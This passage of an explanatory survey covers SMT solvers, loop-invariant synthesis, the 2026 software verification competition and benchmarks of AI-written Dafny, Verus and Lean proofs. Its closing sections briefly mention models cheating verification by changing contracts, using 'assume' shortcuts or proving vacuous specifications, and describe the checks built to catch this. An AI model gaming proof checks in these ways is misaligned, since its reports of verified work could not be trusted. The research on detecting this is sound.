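Bit-vectors represent machine integers. A common approach called bit-blasting turns a 32-bit integer into 32 true/false variables and each operation into a circuit, so that the SAT solver can decide the formula on its own. This can find the −2³¹ counterexample to the absolute-value program. Multiplication takes a lot of computation because a straightforward circuit for two 32-bit numbers has to combine 1,024 one-bit products.

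A theory is decidable if some algorithm settles every formula in it, given enough time. Whether that is possible often depends on quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists":

| Theory | Decidable without quantifiers? | Decidable with quantifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | yes | yes |
| Linear integer arithmetic | yes | yes |
| Fixed-width bit-vectors | yes | yes |
| Uninterpreted functions | yes | no |
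| Arrays | yes | no |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | no | no |

Combinations can be harder than their parts. For example, linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers becomes undecidable once uninterpreted functions are added.

At SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, entrants rarely fail on quantifier-free formulas from decidable theories. The 2025 competition allowed 20 minutes per formula. The solver Yices2 settled all 3,821 formulas about equality (SMT-COMP, *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)*, 2025) and 539 of the 541 that mix uninterpreted functions with linear real arithmetic (SMT-COMP, *QF_UFLRA (Single Query Track)*, 2025). On bit-vectors, a version of the solver Bitwuzla won, settling 10,523 of 10,703 formulas (SMT-COMP, 2025). When the formulas also contained arrays, Bitwuzla settled 7,555 of 7,574 (SMT-COMP, 2025).

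### A complete query, with a quantifier

Proving a program correct usually requires quantifiers. For instance, "the list is sorted" is a statement about all pairs of positions. Bjørner and de Moura contrast this with symbolic execution, whose formulas usually have no quantifiers.

Shah and colleagues use a query from Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to show how the parts of a solver work together. The program goes through a list a and raises a number ub to match any larger entry. The loop invariant is that a[j] ≤ ub for all j with 0 ≤ j < i. The solver has to show that one more pass through the loop preserves this invariant. After the pass, the new bound ub′ is the larger of ub and a[i], and the invariant must also cover position i.

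The solver looks for a counterexample, an index k with 0 ≤ k < i + 1 and a[k] > ub′. It applies the old invariant to k, and the SAT solver splits the problem into two cases:

- If k < i, the old invariant gives a[k] ≤ ub, and ub ≤ ub′. This contradicts a[k] > ub′.
- If k ≥ i, then k = i, because k is an integer below i + 1. Congruence closure gives a[k] = a[i], which is at most ub′, so this case fails too.

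In the second case, the arithmetic solver must pass the equality k = i to the part that handles congruence. Theory solvers cooperate by exchanging such equalities.

The proof is short, but the original query has about 6,000 lines because Verus includes many general axioms about lists and other data types. Most of them are irrelevant to any one proof, and the solver has to find the few it needs.

### Why solvers return "unknown" or run out of time

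The invariant in that example applies to infinitely many integers j, but the proof needed only j = k. Solvers usually choose such values by matching patterns. Verus marks the invariant with the pattern a[j], so when the term a[k] appears, the solver applies the invariant to k.

Pattern matching can go on for ever, as Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, show with a small example:

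```
for all x: f(x + 1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

The term f(0) matches the pattern f(x), which gives f(1) > f(0). Then f(1) matches, and so on. After three steps the solver has f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts the last line. Without the last line there would be no contradiction, and the solver could go on to f(4), f(5) and so on without end. Verifiers therefore limit the depth of such chains. If the limit is too low, the solver misses proofs and returns "unknown", and if it is too high, the solver may run out of time.

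Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide every formula with quantifiers and uninterpreted functions. A program with a bug is particularly hard to handle, because a counterexample has to satisfy every instance of a "for all" statement, and there may be infinitely many instances. The solver may therefore return "unknown" despite the bug.

Nonlinear integer arithmetic is undecidable even without quantifiers. It arises whenever a program multiplies two integer variables, like y × q in Hoare's division program. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution. Even a short equation can be very hard to solve. Mathematicians found the first integer solution of x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 only in 2019, and all three numbers have 17 digits. Limiting the integers to 32 or 64 bits makes the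 problem decidable, but there may still be far too many cases to search.

The competition results are much weaker here. In SMT-COMP's *QF_UFNIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), Yices2 came first, settling 264 of 339 quantifier-free nonlinear integer formulas. In SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), where the formulas are about equality and contain quantifiers, cvc5 won, settling 1,714 of 4,426 and timing out on the rest. With both quantifiers and nonlinear integers, cvc5 settled 3,772 of 6,313, according to SMT-COMP's *UFNIA (Single Query Track)* (2025). That share is higher than for equality, but the formulas are different, so it doesn't mean that adding multiplication makes problems easier.

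### Why a harmless edit can break a proof

Renaming a variable or reordering two definitions doesn't change what a program does, but it can make a working proof fail, a problem researchers call instability. The edit changes the order in which the solver makes its guesses and applies quantified statements, and a different order can make the search much longer.

Cebeci and colleagues found that the depth limits are one cause. Suppose the limit in their example is 3 and the formula has a second quantified statement that includes f(x + 2) > f(x). Because this statement creates more new terms, each use of it counts as three steps. The solver can reach f(2) either by using the first statement twice, at depth 2, or by using the second once, at depth 3. The proof still needs one more step, f(3) > f(2). If f(2) is at depth 2, this step is within the limit and the solver finds the contradiction, but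 if f(2) is at depth 3, the step exceeds the limit and the solver returns "unknown". Earlier versions of Z3 could give f(2) either depth, depending on the search order.

The researchers changed Z3 to keep the smallest depth it has found, and version 5.0 includes the change. They tested it on 55 queries from a collection known for instability, mostly from Dafny projects. For each query they ran 100 variants, including the original, that differed only in variable names, the order of the statements or the solver's random seed. The number of queries that were proved in some variants and "unknown" in others fell from 27 with the old method to 4 with the new one. "Unknown" results fell from 489 to 29 out of 5,500 runs. Timeouts barely changed, from 1,813 to 1,779, so about a third of the runs still failed.

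Those queries were chosen because they were difficult. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) used a broader sample, from bounded model checking, symbolic execution and SMT-COMP, and changed only the order of the statements. It counted a formula as unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if the solver finished some versions but timed out on a substantial share. By this standard, 0 to 9% of randomly chosen formulas were unstable, depending on the source and the solver. Among formulas picked because at least one solver had timed out on them, the figure ranged from 1% to 29%, and was highest for Z3 on formulas from bounded model checking. In some cases one ordering took almost no time, while the original took nearly 16 minutes.

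An unstable solver can still be sound. If it proves one version of a formula, the result also holds for every equivalent version. But programmers may have to repair a proof after an unrelated edit.

### Solvers in current use

Z3 and cvc5 are the main SMT solvers for program verification, and some verifiers use Alt-Ergo. Yices2 and Bitwuzla are strong on formulas without quantifiers. At SMT-COMP 2026, Bitwuzla combined with the parallel SAT solver Mallob won the 64-core contest for bit-vectors, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by Mallob's developers.

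According to the same report, the best single-core solver in the 2026 SAT Competition was a version of Kissat with an added tool for exploiting symmetry. It solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. Mallob solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each on 32 cores, and 301 within 200 seconds each on 800 cores. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires every solver in the main contest to supply a certificate for each answer, whether satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

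Shah and colleagues built the solver Sundance to do the same job with much less code. It has about 13,600 lines, compared with about 519,000 for Z3 and 358,000 for cvc5, and it produces a proof whenever it finds a formula unsatisfiable. On 4,086 Verus queries that the developers had set aside for testing, Sundance solved 90.2% within a minute. Alt-Ergo solved 82.8%, cvc5 95.3%, and Z3 97.7% when it also had to produce proofs. On queries from F*, another verification language, Sundance solved only 56.7% and cvc5 54.9%.

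Without proofs, Z3 solved nearly all the queries, but the comparison favours Z3 because the queries all came from projects that programmers had already verified with it. Any code or annotations that Z3 couldn't handle had been rewritten before the test began.

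## Finding loop invariants by solving constraints

In the summing example, a person supplied the invariant and the solver only checked it. To find an invariant automatically, a tool has to look for a formula Inv that passes the same three checks. For a loop "while B do S" with precondition P and postcondition Q, they are:

```
entry:         P ⇒ Inv
preservation:  {Inv ∧ B} S {Inv}
sufficiency:   Inv ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q
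```

So far the solver has searched for values of variables, but here the unknown is a formula, the loop invariant. King and Koutavas (2026) point out in *Learning from Mutants* that finding loop invariants is undecidable in general. Every practical method therefore restricts the search in some way.

### Templates

One restriction is to fix the shape of the invariant in advance and leave only some numbers open. Take this program, with precondition n ≥ 0 and postcondition s = 2n:

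```
i := 0; s := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + 2
```

Suppose the invariant has the form s = a·i + b, called a template, where a and b are unknown numbers. On entry i and s are both 0, so b must be 0. For preservation, assume that s = a·i + b before a pass through the loop. After the pass the two variables are i + 1 and s + 2, so we need s + 2 = a(i + 1) + b. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a = 2, so the invariant is s = 2i.

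Proving the postcondition also requires i ≤ n. Without it, we know only that i ≥ n when the loop ends, so s could still be larger than 2n.

### Removing "for all" with Farkas' lemma

An inequality needs a different template, such as c·i + d·n + e ≤ 0, with c, d and e unknown. Since i and n are integers, the loop condition i < n is the same as i + 1 ≤ n. Preservation then means that for all i and n,

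if c·i + d·n + e ≤ 0 and i − n + 1 ≤ 0, then c(i + 1) + d·n + e ≤ 0

A solver can't try every i and n, and subtracting one inequality from another isn't valid. In 2003 Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma, in *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving*, got around this with Farkas' lemma. The last section used the lemma to show that constraints contradict each other, but it also covers consequences. If some linear inequalities can all hold together, another one follows from them exactly when we can get it by multiplying them by non-negative numbers, adding them up and possibly weakening the result by a constant. Preservation therefore holds if there are non-negative numbers μ, λ and κ such that

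c(i + 1) + d·n + e = μ(c·i + d·n + e) + λ(i − n + 1) − κ

The two sides are equal for all i and n only if their coefficients match:

```
for i:         c = μ·c + λ
for n:         d = μ·d − λ
constants:     c + e = μ·e + λ − κ
```

The variables i and n are gone, and so is the "for all" over them. The solver now must find about seven numbers, which is the kind of problem it is designed to solve. The entry condition adds the constraints d ≤ 0 and e ≤ 0.

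One solution is c = 1, d = −1 and e = 0, with λ = 1 and the other multipliers 0. This gives the invariant i − n ≤ 0, or i ≤ n. Setting everything to 0 also works, but it gives the useless invariant 0 ≤ 0. To exclude it, the tool also requires i ≤ n to hold when the loop ends. This leaves only positive multiples of i − n ≤ 0. Together with s = 2i, the invariant i ≤ n proves that s = 2n.

The drawback is that μ·c, μ·d and μ·e are products of unknowns. When a solver refutes ordinary linear constraints, the coefficients are given and it has to find only the multipliers, so the problem stays linear. Here the coefficients are also unknown, which makes the constraints nonlinear. Such constraints are decidable over the real numbers, but the general methods take exponential time.

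If we fix μ, the constraints become linear again. For i ≤ n, the right value is 0, because the loop condition alone guarantees the bound after the pass. For s = 2i, it is 1, because s − 2i never changes. Colón and colleagues solve their main example by a similar split into cases. Rybalchenko explains in *Constraint Solving for Program Verification* that test runs can also help. When n = 3, the loop reaches i = 3, so any invariant of this form must satisfy 3c + 3d + e ≤ 0. That constraint contains no multipliers, and adding it can make the rest much easier to solve.

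For programs whose steps are linear, the method of Colón and colleagues can in principle find every linear invariant that linear inequalities can prove. In practice, they could search for several inequalities at once only in the smallest programs. For a three-variable model of a moving robot, searching for even a single inequality gave a result too large to simplify, so they looked for invariants with at most two variables at a time.

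### Abstract interpretation and widening

The dominant technique at the time was abstract interpretation, which builds an invariant step by step. It starts with the states in which the program enters the loop, adds the states the program can reach after another pass, and continues until nothing new appears. To keep this manageable, it stores only a rough description of the states, such as a range for each variable.

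Suppose a loop starts with i = 0 and adds 1 while i < 100. The analysis extends the range for i by one each round, from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2]. Reaching the limit would take a hundred rounds, and if the limit were an unknown n, the analysis might never end. The analysis therefore uses widening, which drops a bound that keeps moving and here gives [0, ∞). This range is a correct invariant, but it has no upper limit. Another round often recovers the limit. Only values below 100 enter the loop body, so i is at most 100 after it, and the range shrinks to [0, 100].

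If the programmer writes i ≠ 100 instead of i < 100, that repair fails, because removing 100 from [0, ∞) leaves a set whose smallest enclosing range is still [0, ∞). The template method avoids this problem because it never overshoots. Colón and colleagues give another example, in which i starts at 1 and only increases while the loop also changes two other variables. The template method finds the obvious invariant i ≥ 1, which Cousot and Halbwachs's 1978 analysis of linear relations between variables misses.

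Abstract interpretation remains useful because it can analyze programs far too large for the template method. It is also sound, so the invariants it finds are true even when widening makes them too weak to prove the postcondition.

### Invariants with "or", procedures and unknown preconditions

Some programs need an invariant with an "or" in it. In 2008 Gulwani, Srivastava and Venkatesan, in *Program Analysis as Constraint Solving*, gave this example, where y can start with any value:

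```
x := −50
while x < 0 do
    x := x + y
    y := y + 1
assert y > 0
```

The invariant is x < 0 ∨ y > 0. It holds on entry because x is −50. If a pass raises x from a negative number to 0 or more, y must have been positive, and it stays positive when the pass adds 1 to it. When the loop ends, x < 0 is false, so y > 0 must be true. Linear inequalities joined only by "and" cannot express a sufficient invariant for this loop.

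Their template joins inequalities with both "and" and "or", up to a chosen number of each. After applying Farkas' lemma, the tool represents every unknown by a few bits and passes the problem to a SAT solver. It begins with 3 bits for each coefficient, 6 for each constant and 1 for each multiplier. If the solver finds no solution, the tool tries again with more bits and a larger template.

Here a satisfiable formula means that the program is correct, whereas in the earlier sections an unsatisfiable one did. The satisfying values give an invariant and the multipliers that prove it. An unsatisfiable formula means only that no invariant of that shape and size works. The tool can also miss an invariant whose proof depends on the variables being integers, which Farkas' lemma doesn't take into account.

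The same approach can find contracts for procedures, by using templates for the precondition and postcondition. One test was a well-known puzzle by John McCarthy:

M(n) = n − 10 if n > 100, and M(M(n + 11)) otherwise

To prove that M(19) + M(119) = 200, the tool found two contracts: M(n) = 91 if n ≤ 100, and M(n) = n − 10 if 101 ≤ n ≤ 119. It didn't look for a contract for n > 119 because the proof didn't require one.

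A tool can also treat the program's precondition as unknown and search for the weakest one that makes the assertions hold. Gulwani and colleagues first left the precondition unconstrained, and the solver returned "false", which is always correct because it allows no inputs. Repeatedly asking the solver for a weaker precondition was slow. In one program, the answers went from i ≥ j + 127 to i ≥ j + 126 and so on, down to i ≥ j. The researchers instead required a precondition that stops working if its boundary moves or tilts slightly, which gave i ≥ j directly.

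With some changes to the program, this method can describe the inputs that cause a bug. For example, one program starts x at 0 and adds y to it as long as x < n, asserting on each pass that x < 200. The tool reported that the assertion fails whenever 0 < y < 9 and n ≥ 200 + y. A programmer learns more from this condition than from a single failing input, although it misses some cases, such as y = 7 and n = 204, where the assertion fails when x reaches 203.

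The experiments covered 38 analyses, mostly of short programs that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate specialized methods. The solver took between 0.08 and 80 seconds on each, including 72 seconds on the McCarthy puzzle. These times are for the template size that worked and exclude failed attempts with smaller templates.

### Proving that loops end, or that they don't

To prove that a loop terminates, a tool has to find a variant function, now usually called a ranking function. It can use a template for this too. Rybalchenko takes the loop "while x < y do x := x + 1" and looks for an expression p·x + q·y that has a lower bound whenever the loop body runs and falls by at least 1 on each pass. The solver returns y − x. For the program with s and i, the same constraints give n − i.

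The constraints for ranking functions are easier to solve than those for invariants. An invariant is both an assumption and a conclusion of the preservation check, but a ranking function appears only in the conclusion. The multipliers therefore apply only to known numbers, so the constraints are linear and linear programming can solve them quickly.

Many loops also need an invariant. For instance, "while x > 0 do x := x − y" ends for every x only if y is at least 1. *Automatic Program Analysis using Max-SMT* (Larraz Hurtado, 2015) searches for the ranking function and the invariant together. Some of the conditions are optional and have weights, so if no ranking function exists, the solver can still return a function that satisfies most of the conditions, which the analysis can use to make progress.

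Failing to find a ranking function doesn't prove that a loop runs forever. To prove that, a tool can look for a recurrence set, which is a set of states that the program can reach and from which it can always make another pass through the loop and still be in the set. Gulwani and colleagues instead use their precondition search. They put "assert false" at the end of the program, so the only safe inputs are those for which the program never reaches the assertion. One test program alternately subtracts 1 from i and adds 1 to it while i ≥ 0. The tool finds that the program never ends if i ≥ 1. If i starts at 0, the first subtraction makes it negative and the loop stops.

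### Constrained Horn clauses

Many tools now write the search for invariants in a common format, constrained Horn clauses. Each clause is an implication. On the left are ordinary constraints and any number of unknown relations, and on the right is either one unknown relation or "false". Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*, lists tools that use the format for C, Java, Android, Rust and Solidity, a language for programs on blockchains. The program with s and i becomes three clauses:

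```
n ≥ 0 ∧ i = 0 ∧ s = 0              ⇒  Inv(i, s, n)
Inv(i, s, n) ∧ i < n               ⇒  Inv(i + 1, s + 2, n)
Inv(i, s, n) ∧ i ≥ n ∧ s ≠ 2n      ⇒  false
```

These are the entry, preservation and sufficiency checks. If some formula for Inv makes all three clauses true, the program is correct. Otherwise, a chain of steps leads from the entry clause to "false", and that chain is a counterexample. Procedures can also be written as clauses. For example, the second case of McCarthy's puzzle is n ≤ 100 ∧ M(n + 11, r) ∧ M(r, t) ⇒ M(n, t), where M(n, t) means that the procedure can return t for input n.

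With the problem in this form, developers can build a solver once and use it for many languages. Two of the main solvers are Spacer, which is part of Z3, and Eldarica. They don't need a template and can use several techniques to find Inv.

**Interpolation** finds candidate facts for an invariant by examining one possible failing path at a time. Rybalchenko's example assumes y ≥ z, runs the loop "while x < y do x := x + 1" and asserts x ≥ z. A run that skips the loop and fails would need y ≥ z, x ≥ y and x + 1 ≤ z, which is impossible. Adding the first two inequalities gives x ≥ z. This fact is called an interpolant because it follows from the part of the path before the assertion, contradicts the failure condition, and mentions only variables that both parts share. It rules out failure on this path and may do so on others, so the tool tries it as part of an invariant.

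**Property-directed reachability** starts from bad states and works backwards. In the program with s and i, one bad final state is i = 5, n = 3, s = 10. The pass before it would have started with i = 4 and n = 3, but the loop condition is false there, so no pass leads to the bad state and the solver can rule it out. The solver then tries to generalize. Here it could replace "not (i = 5 and n = 3)" with i ≤ n. It keeps a separate list of such facts for each number of passes. When the lists for two successive numbers are the same, the facts in them form an invariant. If the backward search reaches a starting state, it has found a counterexample.

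In the preservation check, **k-induction** assumes that the property held on each of the last k passes, not just the last one. Suppose a and b both start at 1 and a loop keeps swapping them. The property a = 1 fails ordinary induction because b could be 2, and the swap would then make a equal 2. But if a was 1 on two successive passes, both numbers must be 1, so a will be 1 on the next pass too. The tool also has to check the first k passes directly. The method needs no new formula, but for many programs no k is large enough. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) gives a comparison in which ESBMC, a C verifier that uses k-induction, solved 68 of 133 small programs with loops.

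### Guesses from language models

Invariants are often hard to find but easy to check, so researchers have tried having language models propose them. In the same comparison, Lemur, which combines GPT-4 with a conventional verifier, solved 107 of the 133 programs.

A wrong guess, like a wrong invariant written by a person, can't lead to a false proof if the verifier is sound. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple procedure with two checks. In one, the verifier checks whether the guess is true every time the program reaches the loop. In the other, it assumes the guess and checks whether the assertion follows. The tool reports a proof only if both checks succeed.

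If a model proposes the invariant "false", every assertion follows from it, but the check of the invariant itself fails if any run reaches the loop. Bug reports are also reliable because an assumption can only remove runs from consideration, so an assertion that fails on one of the remaining runs also fails in the original program. The model must not be able to change the program or its specification.

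A guessed invariant can be correct but too weak to prove the goal. For example, knowing that x > 0 doesn't help prove that x is never 700, but knowing that x always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 does. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a guess that is almost strong enough. In the example, j counts from 1 to m, and each pass through the loop adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The goal is to prove that a ends up between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but it left out the upper limit j ≤ m + 1.

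When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the useful one with the assertion itself, which the loop doesn't preserve. They then had the model write out its proof and translate each step into a formula. An SMT solver found that the proof wrongly inferred j = m + 1 from j > m. With this feedback, the model added the missing limit. With GPT-4.1, the tool built on this idea solved 445 of 460 C programs, and 47 of 50 that involved nonlinear properties.

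Results are weaker when the comparison is with a strong conventional verifier. Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 programs, averaging 52 lines, alongside the verifier UAutomizer. The best was GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. With a limit of 60 seconds, its guesses let UAutomizer solve 21 programs that it couldn't solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, they added only one. The researchers examined 50 of the top three models' guesses that had led to timeouts. Only 7 were wrong, while 19 repeated the assertion and 9 were trivial.

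Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, found a similar gap on 123 harder cases. GPT-5.2's invariants were correct 72% of the time but sped up verification only 37% of the time. One example loop starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then repeatedly adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y ≤ 0. UAutomizer's invariant was a list of 21 cases, 603 characters long. A language model shortened it to 5x + 3y = 300, which halved the verification time. The template a·x + b·y = c would also give this equation, since preservation requires 3a = 5b and entry requires 100b = c.

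Pinto and colleagues trained small models on such simplified invariants, and the share of correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 23% to 44%. King and Koutavas instead trained small models on mistakes. They altered correct Dafny invariants, for example by changing < to ≤ or deleting a condition, and kept the versions that Dafny rejected. The model learned to restore the original invariant from the error message, and to fill in invariants that the researchers had removed entirely. On 472 test programs, its success rate on the first attempt rose from 8.1% to 50.8%.

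Language models can also help find bugs that appear only after many passes through a loop. Jiang's example is a loop that adds 2 to x on each of the first 500 passes and leaves x unchanged for the next 500. An assertion fails after exactly 1,000 passes, when x equals the number of passes. A model proposes summaries such as "these 500 passes add 1,000 to x", so that the solver doesn't have to follow every step. A false summary could produce a false bug report, so the solver has to prove each one. It starts with summaries of 2, 4 and 8 passes and combines them into longer ones. Jiang's tool solved 228 of the 260 problems that Spacer had failed to solve in 30 minutes. It found 42 bugs, compared with 22 without summaries.

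The strongest results on longer programs come from agents that receive details of a failed proof and try again. In *Schwarz*, Ke, Wu and Li (2026) give an agent the exact formula that the solver couldn't settle. The agent can propose a missing intermediate fact or switch from bit-vectors to ordinary integers where that is valid, and each change must pass the checker. On 1,000 C programs from the 2026 software verification competition, averaging 1,427 lines, the system solved 91.5%, compared with 60.1% for CPAchecker, and accepted no wrong answers. The researchers selected the programs themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to the full competition.

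## What software verifiers and AI-written proofs achieve today

### The 2026 software verification competition

SV-COMP, an annual competition, is the largest comparison of automatic software verifiers. In 2026 it had 36,402 C tasks and 61 verifiers for C, many of which entered only some categories (Beyer and Strejček, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, 2026).

Each task combines a program with one property, and the organizers know the right answer in advance. The verifier has 15 minutes of processor time to report whether the program has the property. There are six properties:

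- The program never calls a certain function. Failed assertions call this function, so the property covers assertions.
- The program accesses and frees memory correctly, and never loses track of any.
- The program frees all its memory before it ends.
- Operations on signed integers never overflow.
- Threads running at the same time never interfere through unprotected access to the same memory (a data race).
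- The program always finishes.

Only the first can express what a particular program should compute. The others apply to almost any program, so nobody has to write a specification for them.

A verifier gets 2 points for correctly reporting that a program has the property and 1 point for finding a real violation. It loses 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm, so one wrong proof cancels sixteen correct ones. In many categories it must also supply a witness, such as the loop invariants behind a proof or a description of a failing run. If no other tool can confirm the witness, the answer earns no points.

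These three verifiers had the highest overall scores, out of a possible 60,609:

| Verifier | Score | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 31,472 | 16,550 (45%) | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 27,979 | 21,632 (59%) | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 | 16,158 (44%) | 2 | 3 |

CPAchecker solved about 5,000 more tasks than UAutomizer but came second, because the competition divides the tasks into six groups and weights them equally. The 2,146 termination tasks, where UAutomizer did much better, count as much as the 14,375 tasks in the largest group.

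The leading verifiers rarely give wrong answers. UAutomizer's three wrong proofs amount to about one in 4,000 of its reports that a program is correct. A verifier that uses a sound method can still be wrong if it has a bug or interprets the program differently from the organizers. Beyer and Strejček note that C has no clear formal semantics. Tools that don't aim for soundness do far worse under these rules. An old version of Infer, a bug-finder developed at Facebook, scored −131,447 on one group of tasks.

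The verifiers use most of the methods from the last three sections, and many combine several. For example, UAutomizer uses interpolation. Symbiotic, which uses symbolic execution, scored highest for finding bugs. A version of ESBMC that uses k-induction came second in the largest group.

Abstract interpretation was the fastest way to prove programs correct. Goblint, which uses it, proved 10,364 programs correct in 24 hours of processor time, while UAutomizer needed 200 hours for 11,686. Goblint had no wrong proofs, but it earned no points for finding bugs. Using a rough description of a program's states, Goblint can show that no failure is possible, but when a failure seems possible, it often can't tell whether a real run would reach it.

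Many of the verifiers share solvers. Common ones include the SMT solvers Z3, cvc5, MathSAT and Bitwuzla, the SAT solvers MiniSat and Glucose, and the Horn clause solver Eldarica.

### Code from industry

One group of 4,394 tasks comes from real software, including Linux device drivers, the BusyBox collection of Unix utilities and a C library from Amazon Web Services. Mopsa, another tool that uses abstract interpretation, had the best score, solving 1,920 tasks (44%) with no wrong answers.

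This group also includes Intel's TDX module, the software that isolates virtual machines on Intel's server chips from whoever operates the server. A bug in it could expose a customer's data. The number of tasks from the module rose from 146 in 2025 to 836 in 2026. The organizers also added a function that can assign arbitrary values to an entire data structure in one call.

Some companies use verified software in production. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon use Verus, the verifier for Rust that sends its formulas to Z3. Researchers have also used Verus to build VeriSMo, a security module for virtual machines that serves a similar purpose to TDX.

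AWS took a different approach with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Cloudflare and MongoDB also use Cedar. AWS engineers wrote a specification in Lean, a proof assistant in which people write more of each proof themselves. They then tested the Rust production code against the Lean version, so the link between the proofs and the running program still depends on testing.

Tan says that published projects often have three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, and that large ones can take experts years. As a result, developers have mostly limited verification to critical components such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography.

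### AI-written annotations

People spend much of this effort writing contracts, invariants and intermediate assertions. Language models can now write them, and verifiers such as Dafny and Verus can check the result. A wrong invariant can't lead to a false proof, so people mainly need to check that the contract describes what they want, which the verifier can't check.

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 turn published algorithms into verified Dafny programs. The model first wrote the algorithm in pseudocode, along with a contract, for a person to review. A tool then locked the contract and every definition it depends on, since changing a definition can weaken a contract without changing its text.

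Before attempting a proof, the model tested its invariants on a Python version of the program. One test takes a state from a real run, changes it slightly so that the invariant still holds, and runs the loop body once. If the invariant is then false, it is too weak for a proof by induction, even if it holds in every real run. After testing, the model wrote the proof in Dafny and used the verifier's error messages to repair it.

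The researchers verified 37 algorithms in more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. For 19 of them, the first successful proof came about a day after work began. The largest tests whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two of its points. It took two weeks and 9,731 lines, and the researchers know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it. The slowest to verify took 123 days, including long periods without progress.

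Most of the difficulty came from getting the solver to finish, not from the mathematics. In one proof, 36 obligations timed out because the solver had too many facts to process. Hiding most of the definitions and revealing them only where they were needed removed all the timeouts and cut the solver's work by 93%.

These results probably overstate how easily AI could verify ordinary software. The algorithms are well known, so the models had probably seen them in training, and the programs were new Dafny code rather than existing production code. The researchers also did not compare the results with those of people working without AI.

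### Which parts of the work are hardest for AI

Benchmarks differ in how much the model must write. DafnyBench requires the least, because its 782 programs already have code and contracts, and the model only has to restore the missing invariants and assertions.

The best result in the original 2024 test was 68%. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 68.5% on its first attempt. The system returns Dafny's error messages to the model and lets it try again, up to 20 times. It rejects any answer that changes the contract or uses a shortcut such as "assume" to avoid proving something. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports 96%, but according to Tan, that is the share that at least one model solved, and the best single model solved about 89%.

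A harder task, which Bursuc and colleagues call vericoding, is to write both the code and the proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications. Models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These percentages don't measure how much harder one language is than another, because the problems differ between languages and many are simple.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, made a fairer comparison by writing equivalent contracts in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms. They also used a language model to reject programs that cheated or implemented a different algorithm from the one requested:

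| Model and result | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, verified | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, also passed the second check | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, also passed the second check | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Gemini had 15 rounds of repair and GPT-5.3 Codex had 8, so the comparison between the two models is rough. Some of the rejected programs were correct but too simple. For example, a model might leave out a step that makes the algorithm fast but isn't in the contract.

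Systems built for proving now do much better in Lean. *Eureka* (November 2026) lists a model trained for this task that proves 62.3% of AlgoVeri, although another model supplied the code. On VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems, four systems that learn from Lean's error messages each prove at least 84.7%, while general-purpose models prove at most 19.6%, even with 128 attempts.

The hardest version starts from a description in ordinary English, so the model must write the specification too. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested this on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Verus. In the reference solutions, the median problem has 33 lines of code, 26 of specification and 94 of proof. GPT-5.5 had the best overall results with a single attempt:

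| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Write the proof, given the code and specification | 13.8% |
| Write all three from the description | 6.8% |

Models can do much better than their first attempts suggest. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate for proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. Ten independent attempts without feedback reached only 20.5%. Breen and colleagues found a similar improvement on 250 contest problems with contracts already written in Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% on its first try, while their system solved 56.4%.

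Agents also do well on code from real projects. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight open-source Verus projects. The best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of them. Better models have come out since all these tests were run, so current success rates are probably higher.

### Proofs of weak specifications

A high success rate means little if the specifications are too weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. In outline:

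```
Max(nums) returns result   ensures result ≥ 0
                           result := 0
```

Dafny accepts this program because 0 ≥ 0. But for the list 5, 3, 7 it returns 0 instead of 7.

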